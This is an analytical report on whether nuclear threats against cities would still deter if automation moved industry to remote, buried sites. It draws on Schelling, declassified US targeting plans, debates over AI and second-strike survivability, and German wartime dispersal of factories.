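# Nuclear deterrence when industry and military production leave the cities

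## What does a nuclear threat against cities put at risk?

Nuclear deterrence uses the prospect of nuclear attack to dissuade an adversary from war or some other act. Large cities have been central to it since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. In the industrial countries of the twentieth century, a large city usually held factories, rail yards and ministries as well as many people. Because one weapon could destroy all of these together, strategists seldom had to ask which of these the threat depended on.

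Automation might partly separate a country's production from its cities. Suppose a country's factories, data centers and arms plants ran with few or no workers on site, and the country put them in deserts and under mountains, far from its big towns. No country has an economy like that today, and nobody knows how much of one could be built. A threat against the country's largest city would still put millions of lives at risk, and perhaps the government, but it would no longer put much of the country's production at risk. This raises the question of whether the country's leaders would fear the threat as much as before.

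### Punishment, denial and the power to hurt

A state can deter an attack by threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards, which is deterrence by punishment, or by making the attack unlikely to achieve anything, which is deterrence by denial. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* takes the distinction from Snyder, an American theorist. Karl Mueller applies it to AI facilities in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Hardening sites, hiding them or making them more resilient is denial, and so is moving factories into the mountains. Threatening to burn a city is punishment. The better a country protects its industry through denial, the less an adversary can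 threaten to destroy.

Strategists also sort nuclear threats by target. Countervalue targeting aims at what an adversary values, traditionally its cities, population and industry. Counterforce targeting aims at the adversary's weapons, above all its nuclear forces and their command. Arms plants can fall into either category. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts "war-supporting capabilities" among counterforce targets, which would include a missile factory. Older usage treated the factory as industry, and therefore as a countervalue target. When the factory was in a city, the classification made little difference to people living nearby, because a nuclear strike on it would endanger them either way.

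Punishment also depends on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. If the enemy could destroy a state's whole arsenal in that attack, the state would have nothing left to punish it with.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why the prospect of punishment should influence anyone. He distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds a thing whatever the enemy may want, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only through the victim's wish to avoid pain, so it needs a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. Carrying out the threat gains nothing directly. Schelling observes that a hundred million deaths would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they all came afterwards,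 and that only the expectation of them could help. He concludes that whoever makes the threat has to know what the adversary treasures, and that the adversary has to understand which behavior will bring on the violence and believe that behaving otherwise will avert it.

Schelling notes that drivers get their way at an intersection by threatening damage to both cars, and that the threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle." An unstaffed factory likewise has no one inside to frighten, but an adversary can still frighten the people elsewhere who own it or depend on it. Destroying a remote plant can therefore still serve as punishment, through whatever harm its loss causes them.

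Before nuclear weapons, an army generally had to win before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, and Schelling thought this mattered more than the size of the explosions. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, builds on this point and argues that the essence of the nuclear revolution is the mutual vulnerability of major cities. As a result, the size of an economy no longer decides whether a state is safe from invasion. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of the United States', yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure. Fearon expects this to hold even if advanced AI brings a rival massive economic growth. The reasoning is persuasive, but it assumes that the prospect of losing some cities is bad enough to restrain the richer side,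 and separating cities from production calls that assumption into question.

### Cities as hostages

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, had already likened a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. He accepted the uncomfortable implication that weapons that can only hurt civilians may be more stabilizing, because they cannot attack the other side's strategic forces and so nobody is tempted to strike first.

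Cities are useful as hostages only while they survive. In June 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a general war the United States should aim at Soviet military forces and spare the population, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American cities. Schelling examined the proposal in a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that if a state could destroy the enemy's cities just as well twelve or forty-eight hours later, and waiting made no decisive difference to what the enemy could do in the meantime, then destroying them all at once would throw away the main threat that might bring the enemy to terms.

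The proviso about what the enemy could do in the meantime matters here because a city full of arms plants gives an attacker some military reason to hit it early, at least in a war long enough for their output to count. Without the plants, an attacker has very little military reason to do so. By Schelling's logic, then, moving industry away would leave cities valuable to an attacker mainly as hostages, which would strengthen the case for sparing them during a war. This would be true whatever effect the move had on their leaders' fear of losing them.

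Schelling also reported that analysts commonly compared a contest over cities to two cars heading for a collision, and assumed that the driver with the whole family aboard would yield to the driver with only part of the family aboard. The analogy suggests that a country would gain an advantage by moving its industry out of its cities if its rival did not. Schelling was wary of the all-or-nothing framing, though, and the analogy doesn't establish how much of what a country values in its cities is industry.

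### Three things in one place

A nuclear threat against a city puts its people, production and government at risk. Schelling's examples distinguish among these, even where the argument did not require it. In Schelling's reading, the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was the survivors in Tokyo, who could expect more such attacks, rather than Hiroshima's dead or the factories they had worked in. Schelling saw a little military value for the United States in destroying the factories, but thought the bomb's purpose was to inflict pain and threaten more.

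The bombing of London in 1940 shows how attacks on people can affect production. Churchill worried that the early German raids might cause panic. The bombs were pure violence to Londoners, but to the government, Schelling wrote, they were a cause of inefficiency, because they spoiled transport, made people late and left some afraid to go to work. Hurting workers therefore weakened the state even if its leaders felt no pity. Automated production would remove much of this effect. If few workers are needed, terror in the city does little harm to the war effort, and any remaining deterrent force must come from the value that leaders place on the people themselves, or from some other way in which the leaders depend on them.

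In the extracts that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling treats the survival of the enemy's leadership as a separate and critical choice. Destroying the leadership's control over its forces might disorganize an attack, but it might also leave nobody able to stop the war, surrender or negotiate an armistice. Schelling did not think the right choice was obvious. Governments can also leave a city more easily than a workforce can. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie around 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

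Countervalue targeting mostly treated these as one target. Schelling did so in passing when he wrote of "people and their source of livelihood" as a single alternative to military targets. The habit is older than nuclear weapons. Schelling noted that it was never quite clear whether the blockades of the two world wars were meant to make life unendurable for the population or to starve the armed forces of supplies, and that nobody needed to decide so long as either purpose would do. When the United States set a numerical standard for assured destruction in the 1960s, it named both a share of the Soviet population and a share of Soviet industry. The hostage was a productive asset in the ancient precedent that Schelling cited for McNamara's proposal. King Archidamus of Sparta advised leaving Athenian land untouched for as long as possible, as a hostage that was worth more the better its owners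 looked after it.

A rough piece of bookkeeping makes the effect of separation easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that retaliation survives and arrives, and let each *V* be the value that the threatened leaders put on one of the things a city holds. The loss they have to reckon with is then about

*p* × (*V*people + *V*production + *V*government).

When production is in the city, a warhead on the city destroys everything inside the brackets. Once production has moved, the same warhead destroys the people and perhaps the government, and an attacker who also wants to destroy the production has to aim other warheads at it. The sum is too simple, because its terms depend on one another. People in the city live on what the remote plants make. Leaders might also have valued the population partly for what it produced, in which case relocation lowers *V*people too.

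### What moves, and what stays

This report assumes that a large share of manufacturing, power supply and computing moves to dispersed or buried sites that need few workers. It also assumes that most people stay where they are, so an attack on a city would kill about as many as it would today, and that each side can still use its nuclear arsenal to retaliate after an attack. It makes no assumption about whether government leaders remain in the capital.

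People who write about AI and nuclear weapons more often claim that AI will find and destroy an adversary's missiles and submarines before they can fire, or that missile defense will stop whatever is fired. Both claims are about *p*, whereas relocation changes only what is in the brackets. If either claim came true in full, the location of factories would hardly matter to deterrence, because leaders would have no retaliation to fear. If both are false, relocation might still weaken the threat.

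### The dispute over second-strike forces

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that superintelligent systems could disarm a nuclear power by locating its weapons with sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take the idea seriously but are unsure how likely it is. They point out that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not networked, and that physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries in usable form through churning seawater. States that felt threatened could also delegate launch authority or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. These measures would help preserve deterrence but would raise the risk of accidental launch.

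Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment are more confident that deterrence will hold. In the interview, which Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, they considered three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the arsenal, cutting its command and communications, and intercepting the missiles. On submarines, Winter-Levy mainly argued that an attacker must find all of them at the same moment, in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escapes is enough to deny the attacker a victory. Countermeasures such as netting over roads and decoy launchers are often cheap. Interception is no easier, because a defender has under thirty minutes to stop missiles flying at about twenty times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost less than interceptors. They were least sure about cyberattacks on command systems. They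 also made an exception for a very fast AI takeoff, in which a rival would have no time to respond.

Fearon reaches a similar view, arguing that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and leaders would have no sound way to estimate the odds. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI will help hide forces as well as find them, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

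*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case on the other side. It argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country in the lead. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, here meaning what a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of the attacker's spending. Missile defense is uneconomical if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, but it becomes attractive if an interceptor costs $100,000. The leading country could also afford constellations of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

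The tenfold figure looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and overhead another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, between a third and a half of the cost would remain, so reaching a tenth would also require removing most of the production cost. Pimpale replies in part that components are overpriced for the same reasons, citing satellite star trackers, which can sell for over $100,000 and may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A smaller saving could still favor the leader. But Pimpale concedes that the satellites' lasers need clear weather and reach about 200 meters down, and that neither method can follow a submarine continuously.

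*Superintelligence vs the second strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes an intermediate position. Its author doubts that a strike on the weapons alone would suffice, finds a strike combined with missile defense more plausible, and expects existing deterrents mainly to buy time for a state to develop its own AI. In the comments, the author also worries that automation could weaken a state's practical reasons for protecting its civilians.

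The skeptics are more convincing when rivals have years to respond, but their argument is weakest when one side suddenly gains a lead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds it too early for an empirical assessment and expects much to depend on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. Governments are already responding to such doubts. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons.

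The two questions are not fully independent, because a country that can automate its factories might use them to build cheap interceptors, and then *p* would fall along with the value left in the cities. Holding *p* fixed is a simplification for clarity. It assumes that enough warheads always survive and arrive to destroy the other side's largest cities, whoever strikes first and however good either side's AI becomes.

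## Why did war plans that aimed at factories hit cities?

In the first decades of the nuclear age, American planners estimated damage to Soviet industry and deaths among Soviet people separately, even though the same bombs would have caused both. Their declassified plans and studies therefore show how much the threat to each depended on factories and homes being close together.

### The early plans

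Planners took their methods from the Second World War, when bombing whole cities had become an accepted strategy. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, describes the earliest atomic plans as aimed only at cities. The 1948 plan, Fleetwood, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities in a single attack. Another plan, Trojan, raised the number to 300 bombs on Soviet cities and industry.

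By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had bombers that could strike back, and these became the most urgent target. The Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) ranks destroying the Soviet bloc's air power first and destroying its "war-supporting resources" second. The second task led planners to target cities again. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained the study, found one list of more than 1,100 airfields and another of over 1,200 cities. The command had marked the urban-industrial areas of those cities for "systematic destruction."

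In February 1960 President Eisenhower approved the concept of an "Optimum-Mix" target system. It required at least a 75 percent assurance of getting a weapon to each bomb release line, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961). The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which followed, called for attacks on all major cities in the Soviet Union and other communist countries, with as many as ten bombs on some. McKinzie and colleagues report that planners expected 360 to 525 million casualties.

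Even a planner who aimed at a single factory in a city could not have spared the people and buildings around it. McKinzie and colleagues calculated that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding in the air severely damages one- and two-story masonry houses up to about 3.8 kilometers away. Most people that close to a target would die at once. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes at least 80 percent of the deaths in attacks on economic targets to the immediate effects of the explosions. Fallout adds few deaths there because people with enough shelter to survive the blast usually have enough to survive the fallout.

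### How much destruction was enough

In November 1962 McNamara gave President Kennedy an estimate of the damage that would deter a deliberate Soviet attack. He admitted that nobody could give a precise figure, but it seemed reasonable to him that the Soviet Union would be destroyed "as a national society" if it lost 25 percent of its population, about 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity. He called the ability to inflict such losses assured destruction.

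The well-known standard required less damage to industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, formerly of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, gave it as 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. An *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian quotes them describing it as the defense secretary's judgment, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. It did not rest on knowledge of what Soviet leaders feared. As late as 1978, officials reviewing targeting for the Carter administration conceded in *Nuclear Targeting Policy* that they were "not sure what deters the Soviets."

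Analysts were more confident about physical damage. They measured an attack in one-megaton equivalents because the area that blast destroys grows more slowly than the yield. A warhead of *Y* megatons counts as *Y*^(2/3) equivalents, so a one-megaton weapon destroys about 4.6 times the area that a 100-kiloton weapon does, with ten times the yield. Enthoven and Smith reported that 100 one-megaton equivalents delivered in retaliation would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. Doubling the attack to 200 would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industrial capacity.

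McNamara presented a longer table of the same kind, which McKinzie and colleagues reprint. It goes up to 1,600 one-megaton warheads and includes a case in which the Soviet Union had built fallout shelters nationwide.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Deaths, % of population (Enthoven and Smith) | Industry destroyed, % (Enthoven and Smith) | Deaths, % of population (McNamara) | Deaths with nationwide shelters, % (McNamara) | Industry destroyed, % (McNamara) |
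|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 59 | 11 | 7 | 50 |
| 200 | 21 | 72 | 19 | 13 | 65 |
| 400 | – | – | 28 | 21 | 74 |
| 800 | – | – | 39 | 31 | 77 |
| 1,200 | – | – | 45 | 36 | 79 |
| 1,600 | – | – | 49 | 39 | 80 |

At the two levels where the versions overlap, Enthoven and Smith's figures are higher, by two to four percentage points for deaths and by seven to nine for industry. The definition of industry alone could account for differences of this size. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara told President Johnson that the estimates of industrial damage had fallen since the previous year, mainly because his staff now used gross industrial product as their only measure. The old index also gave weight to war-supporting industries, which were so close together that a few weapons would destroy a large percentage of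 them. Censors removed the figures from the released memorandum, so we can't tell from it which definition each version of the table used.

By both Enthoven and Smith's figures and McNamara's, 100 warheads were enough to meet the industrial requirement of the later standard. Killing the required share of the population took nearly 200 by Enthoven and Smith's figures and between 200 and 400 by McNamara's. The population requirement therefore determined how many warheads were needed to meet the standard.

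McNamara also specified that the warheads in his table would fall on cities "so as to maximize fatalities." Industrial losses were a by-product, yet they reached 50 percent before deaths reached 12 percent. An attack aimed at industry would have destroyed at least as much of it with the same number of warheads.

### Why the industrial curve flattens

The first 100 warheads in McNamara's table each destroy, on average, half a percent of Soviet industry. Between 400 and 800 warheads, each additional warhead destroys less than a hundredth of a percent, a fall of more than sixtyfold. Deaths per warhead fall only about fourfold. McNamara explained that a larger attack had to reach smaller and smaller cities, each of which used up a warhead. Beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

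Such towns held many of the Soviet Union's people but little of its industry. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), prepared for the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering, projected that in 1970 even 500 Soviet cities would contain less than 40 percent of the population, while 53 metropolitan areas would contain more than half of the American population. Soviet industry was distributed among cities much as American industry was, but Soviet cities were more compact. Only Moscow and Leningrad covered more than 100 square miles, compared with 62 urban areas in the United States, so an attacker needed fewer weapons to destroy a given share of industry in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

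In the same study, as the surviving share of the Soviet population fell from 95 to 90 percent, the surviving share of industry fell from 80 to 50 percent. Once a fifth of the population was dead, the next 5 percent of deaths came with the loss of only about 5 percent more of industry. The first few percent of deaths occurred in the cities where most of the factories were.

McNamara's companion table for a Soviet attack on the United States suggests that sprawl made industry harder to destroy but did not separate it from people. The table assumes ten-megaton warheads, each worth about 4.6 one-megaton equivalents, but the first 100 destroy only 39 percent of American industry. Going from 400 warheads to 800 adds ten percentage points, compared with three in the Soviet case. American industry was still largely urban, and the first 100 warheads kill 42 percent of the population.

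A simple formula shows where the shape comes from. Suppose a planner ranks places by their share of national industry, from the largest share *s*1 downward, and sends one warhead to each. Let *k* be the kill probability, the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its target. Then *n* warheads destroy on average

*D*(*n*) = *k* × (*s*1 + *s*2 + … + *s*n).

How steeply the curve rises at any point depends on the next listed place's share of industry. If a few places hold most of the industry, the curve climbs fast and then goes nearly flat. If every place holds the same share, it rises in a straight line until the targets run out.

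In a hypothetical case, 1,000 sites each hold a thousandth of the industry, no warhead can destroy two sites, and every warhead works. A hundred warheads then destroy 10 percent of industry, compared with 59 percent in Enthoven and Smith's estimate, and destroying half takes 500. The industrial requirement of the assured-destruction standard, which had been easier to meet than the population requirement, becomes the harder one. If the sites are remote, the strikes on industry also kill few people, so the attacker needs more warheads to meet the population requirement.

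No real economy would divide so evenly, because some plants matter far more than others. The 1965 redefinition suggests that Soviet arms production was more tightly clustered than Soviet industry in general. If a government moved its ordinary factories out of the cities but left a few arms complexes where they were, the curve would still be steep for the production that mattered most in a war.

### Targeting recovery

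President Nixon was first briefed on the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, in January 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, recounts that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were startled by the options, which seemed too large to be credible threats. The smallest used about 3,200 weapons. One of the plan's three tasks was to destroy 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector in the Soviet Union and China, together with the nuclear forces in their cities.

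Burr's figures for 1971 show that a weapon could cover more installations in a city. A preemptive attack on command centers and on military forces outside urban areas used about 3,500 weapons against 2,200 installations. Adding the urban task raised the totals to 4,200 weapons and 6,500 installations. That is 4,300 more installations for 700 more weapons, or about six per added weapon, whereas the smaller attack used more than one weapon per installation. Hard military sites that needed several warheads probably account for some of the contrast, and planners may have reassigned weapons between the two attacks. But Burr notes that some installations in the larger attack stood next to one another, which let planners cover more of them with each weapon.

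Early in 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM 242). It is best remembered for ordering limited nuclear options that might end a war before it reached the cities, but it also changed the aim of an all-out attack. US forces were now to destroy whatever was critical to the enemy's postwar power, influence and ability to recover early as a major power, rather than a set percentage of its industry. In principle, a plant that made parts for many other plants might now matter more than a larger one whose output the country could do without.

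A year later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense drafted a report to President Ford on what this meant in practice. The *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) says that the list of targets would differ from the old one but that the total number of "aiming points", or aimpoints, would not change materially. An aimpoint is a location at which one or more warheads are aimed. The report also warns against equating targets with weapons, because one weapon might destroy several targets close together, while a hard target might need more than one weapon.

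By 1978, impeding Soviet recovery was the war plans' highest priority in a general war. Officials who reviewed the plans that year questioned whether threatening recovery was the most effective deterrent. They also doubted that the plans would hold back recovery in the long term, beyond sharply reducing Soviet output, and had no confidence that a massive exchange would delay Soviet recovery longer than American recovery. For this reason, a memorandum of the period in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980 Volume IV National Security Policy* proposed that the National Security Council reconsider the policy toward Soviet industry.

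The reviewers were even more skeptical about China. They thought threatening industry was unlikely to deter a mostly agrarian society with a small industrial base from attacking its neighbors. China had not yet built much industry, which is different from having built it where attacks can't reach. Still, their doubt shows that officials did not think threatening industry would be equally effective against every economy.

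### Population "per se"

The 1975 report contains the clearest official statement of the problem. Earlier guidance had targeted the urban labor force "to some extent." The new policy removed population "per se" from the list of objectives, and the officials noted that the government could use the change to "reduce the moral onus associated with US nuclear doctrine." In the next sentence they acknowledged that substantial fatalities would still result, because people lived beside the political, economic and military targets. They added that the Soviets or Chinese might avoid these deaths by evacuating their cities.

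Co-location, the presence of people, industry and government in the same place, allowed officials to stop aiming at people while still threatening them. Had Soviet factories stood in empty country, the same change of policy would have removed most of the danger to the population, and a president who wanted to keep that danger would have had to order attacks on homes themselves. Because the factories were in cities, the government could leave open whether the deaths deterred Moscow or were only a side effect of the destruction that did.

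The exception for evacuation dealt with an early version of the separation that automated production might bring about, except that the people would leave and the factories would stay. In 1979 the Pentagon contractor Science Applications considered what the United States would have to do to kill Soviet citizens who had left the cities, in a classified report quoted by McKinzie and colleagues, *The Feasibility of Population Targeting*. To find them, the United States would need better intelligence and communications. It might also have to divert weapons from the factories and accept less damage to industry.

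The contractors may have taken evacuation too seriously, since a government would need days of warning to carry it out and might alarm its enemy by doing so. Relocated industry would not depend on warning, because the factories would already be away from the cities when a war began.

### How much did the 1970s change?

Analysts disagree about whether US planners stopped targeting cities. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) says American strategy has deliberately avoided targeting cities since the mid-1970s, and cites public policy statements from the Nixon through Biden administrations. Dill and Sagan (2025), in *Creeds and Contestation*, call the 1970s change "mere window-dressing." They point out that the new guidance required the military to target at least one industrial site in each of the 250 largest Soviet and 125 largest Chinese urban areas, which increased the number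 of urban targets.

The Chinese half of that rule is hard to explain as an attack on industry, because more than half of China's industry was in 25 cities and the rule sent weapons to a hundred others that had much less. Dill and Sagan conclude that the rule raised expected civilian deaths and reduced the damage to war-supporting industry, and officials later dropped it for that reason. The defense secretary's annual report for fiscal year 1979 still called for the ability to destroy "a minimum of 200 major Soviet cities." For large retaliatory attacks in the 1970s, the evidence favors Dill and Sagan. The institute's case is stronger for the limited options, which did aim at restraint.

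In the 1980s, civilian officials asked for an option to hold back attacks on targets inside cities, but military planners defined an urban area as the part where 95 percent of the residents lived, which left many city centers open to attack. In 1997, according to an official whom Dill and Sagan interviewed, government lawyers objected to language that covered the enemy's whole economic base and insisted that "war-supporting industry" mean only industry that supported war. Under this narrower wording, an arms plant could still be a target even if it was in a city.

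### Declared policy since 2013

The Obama administration's 2013 guidance required nuclear plans to follow the laws of war and stated that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects." The word "intentionally" allows for civilian deaths near a military target, much as "per se" did in 1975.

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) keeps the legal requirement and says that US guidance does not rely on a "counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach." It also says that the United States must hold at risk what adversaries value most. These statements are compatible only if "countervalue" has a narrower meaning than it once did. Some former officials told Dill and Sagan that it now means threatening whatever an enemy values except civilians. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons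 Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count the underlying guidance as the fourth revision since the Cold War. In December 2025 Dill and Sagan still described the American posture as "counterforce only," but cautioned that a later administration could reverse it.

In nine interviews with former officials, Dill and Sagan also found a persistent belief that deterrence depends on the expectation of catastrophic civilian harm. They call this belief a creed because they found no concrete evidence for it. Officials who hold it can renounce attacks on civilians and still count on civilian harm to deter, as long as enough legitimate targets are near people. That position would be harder to maintain if industry moved away from cities.

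Russia and China publish much less about their targets. Russia's official deterrence policy, which President Putin revised in November 2024, refers to inflicting unacceptable damage on an adversary but does not specify what Russian forces would strike. China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, but the pledge does not identify what it would strike in retaliation. Foreign analysts have often inferred from China's small arsenal that it would retaliate against cities, but that inference weakens as the arsenal grows. The US Department of Defense complains that Beijing's lack of transparency leaves its strategy and doctrine in question. Neither government has said publicly whether it would treat a rival's remote factories as targets in their own right.

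## What did dispersed and buried factories achieve in wartime?

Governments at war have tried several times to move their factories out of reach of bombs. Germany scattered and buried much of its aircraft industry between 1943 and 1945, and the Soviet Union moved more than a thousand factories east in 1941 and 1942. Both countries then made more weapons than before, but the relocated plants needed more transport, power and labor than the new sites could easily supply.

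The United States Strategic Bombing Survey gives the fullest account of the German case. Its staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned almost all the surviving political and military leaders.

### Ball bearings and aircraft

According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings when 200 American bombers attacked it on August 17, 1943. In September those plants made 35 percent of their pre-raid output. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months.

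The Germans used the pause to disperse the bearing industry, that is, to split production among sites too far apart for one weapon to destroy two of them. They also drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level, and the Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

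The aircraft industry was less exposed from the start. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) explains that the plants Germany built between 1934 and 1939 stood in open country well outside the towns. Most worked a single shift, so the industry could have lost half its capacity and maintained output by running the other half twice as long. The raids of 1943 still reduced production. The air force accepted 725 Messerschmitt 109 fighters in July and 357 in December, though bad weather and the disruption of moving factories account for part of the fall.

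In the last week of February 1944, Allied bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants. Leaders of the German aircraft program estimated that the damage would halve scheduled output for about two and a half months, according to an article in Engineering and Science Monthly by a member of the Survey's aircraft team. Instead, the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

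Dispersal was only one reason output rose. The increase followed from plans the Germans had made six to nine months earlier. Many of the additional aircraft were small fighters, so output rose less by weight than by number. Machine tools also proved much tougher than the buildings. Saur, the official in charge of fighter production, estimated that damage at the plants hit by March 1944 ran as high as 75 percent for buildings but only 30 percent for machines and tools.

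Saur planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Between April and August 1944, the engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 locations. Allied intelligence lost track of many of them, and estimated that Germany built 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true figure.

The scattered plants were inefficient. Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee for aircraft, estimated that they needed 20 percent more workers, including people to move parts, inspect them and chase late deliveries. Skilled managers were scarce, production runs were shorter, and every new site needed its own set of jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly. Toolmakers could not keep up with the demand for jigs in the second half of 1944. Junkers, one of the largest manufacturers, spent about 50 million reichsmarks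 on dispersing and lost three months' output by moving its engine production into tunnels.

The Survey's aircraft division estimated that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it reported making 53,000. It attributed roughly half of the loss to destroyed plants and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. By this estimate, dispersal reduced output by about 9,000 aircraft, or one in eight of those Germany could otherwise have built. The division thought Germany would probably have lost at least as much production in total without dispersal. If so, dispersal prevented roughly as much loss as it caused, but little more.

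These numbers are uncertain. The same report acknowledges that nobody can determine how much each form of attack contributed, and also suggests that dispersal may have reduced aircraft production more than the bombs did.

### Forests and mines

Messerschmitt hid small wooden factories in the woods around Augsburg. At the Horgau factory, 845 workers on two shifts assembled wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter under green roofs and overhanging trees. Allied pilots destroyed many finished jets parked along the nearby highway, which served as a runway, but never found the exact location of a forest factory. Company officials gave the Survey a comparison of a forest factory and an underground plant.

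| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor area, planned (sq ft) | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| Productive floor area, built (sq ft) | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost (reichsmarks) | 700,000 | 4,076,000 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

The underground plant cost about thirteen times as much per square foot of productive space, but it did protect the work from raids. Hardening, which means building or burying a site so that it survives higher blast pressure, generally gave this protection during the war. Allied bombs failed to penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs of the German submarine pens, and German engineers adapted the design for aircraft factories with walls and roofs 20 to 30 feet thick. They had half finished two of these factories when the war ended.

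Most of the problems with underground factories arose outside the protected space. Daimler-Benz began moving engine parts production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg in the spring of 1944, planning for 7,000 workers and 2,500 machine tools. The mine drew its electricity from the local network, which failed whenever bombs damaged the nearby power plants. Damp corroded the tools, and cold drafts made the workers ill. On March 23, 1945, bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the mine's power cables, main water plant and access road, while inside the mine a few rocks came loose. The company's officials concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry, and that without these and some other provisions the attempt was "a hopeless undertaking."

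Some of these difficulties came from having thousands of people underground. At a Junkers plant in a salt mine, 2,400 workers shared one small elevator to the 1,600-foot level, so shifts had to travel up and down all day. A plant with few workers would need less ventilation, no barracks and no canteen, but it would still need electricity, water, parts and a way to ship its products. The German figures also leave out most of the suffering and death caused by digging. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, used prisoners for much of this work, and thousands of them died in and around the tunnels at Nordhausen.

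### Oil plants and the value of coming back

Germany made its aviation gasoline from coal at 13 large synthetic plants and a few smaller ones. The plants were producing more than 300,000 tons of fuel a month when the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, but they produced only 17,000 tons in September. Monthly output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September.

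The German government put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing, dispersing and burying the oil plants, but each plant was a vast connected structure that was hard to divide. Fuel shortages soon affected the armed forces. The air force cut back pilot training, and early in 1945 the Russians overran 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline. The same plants made most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which is needed for explosives, and by the end of the war munitions workers were filling shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen came from the oil plant at Leuna.

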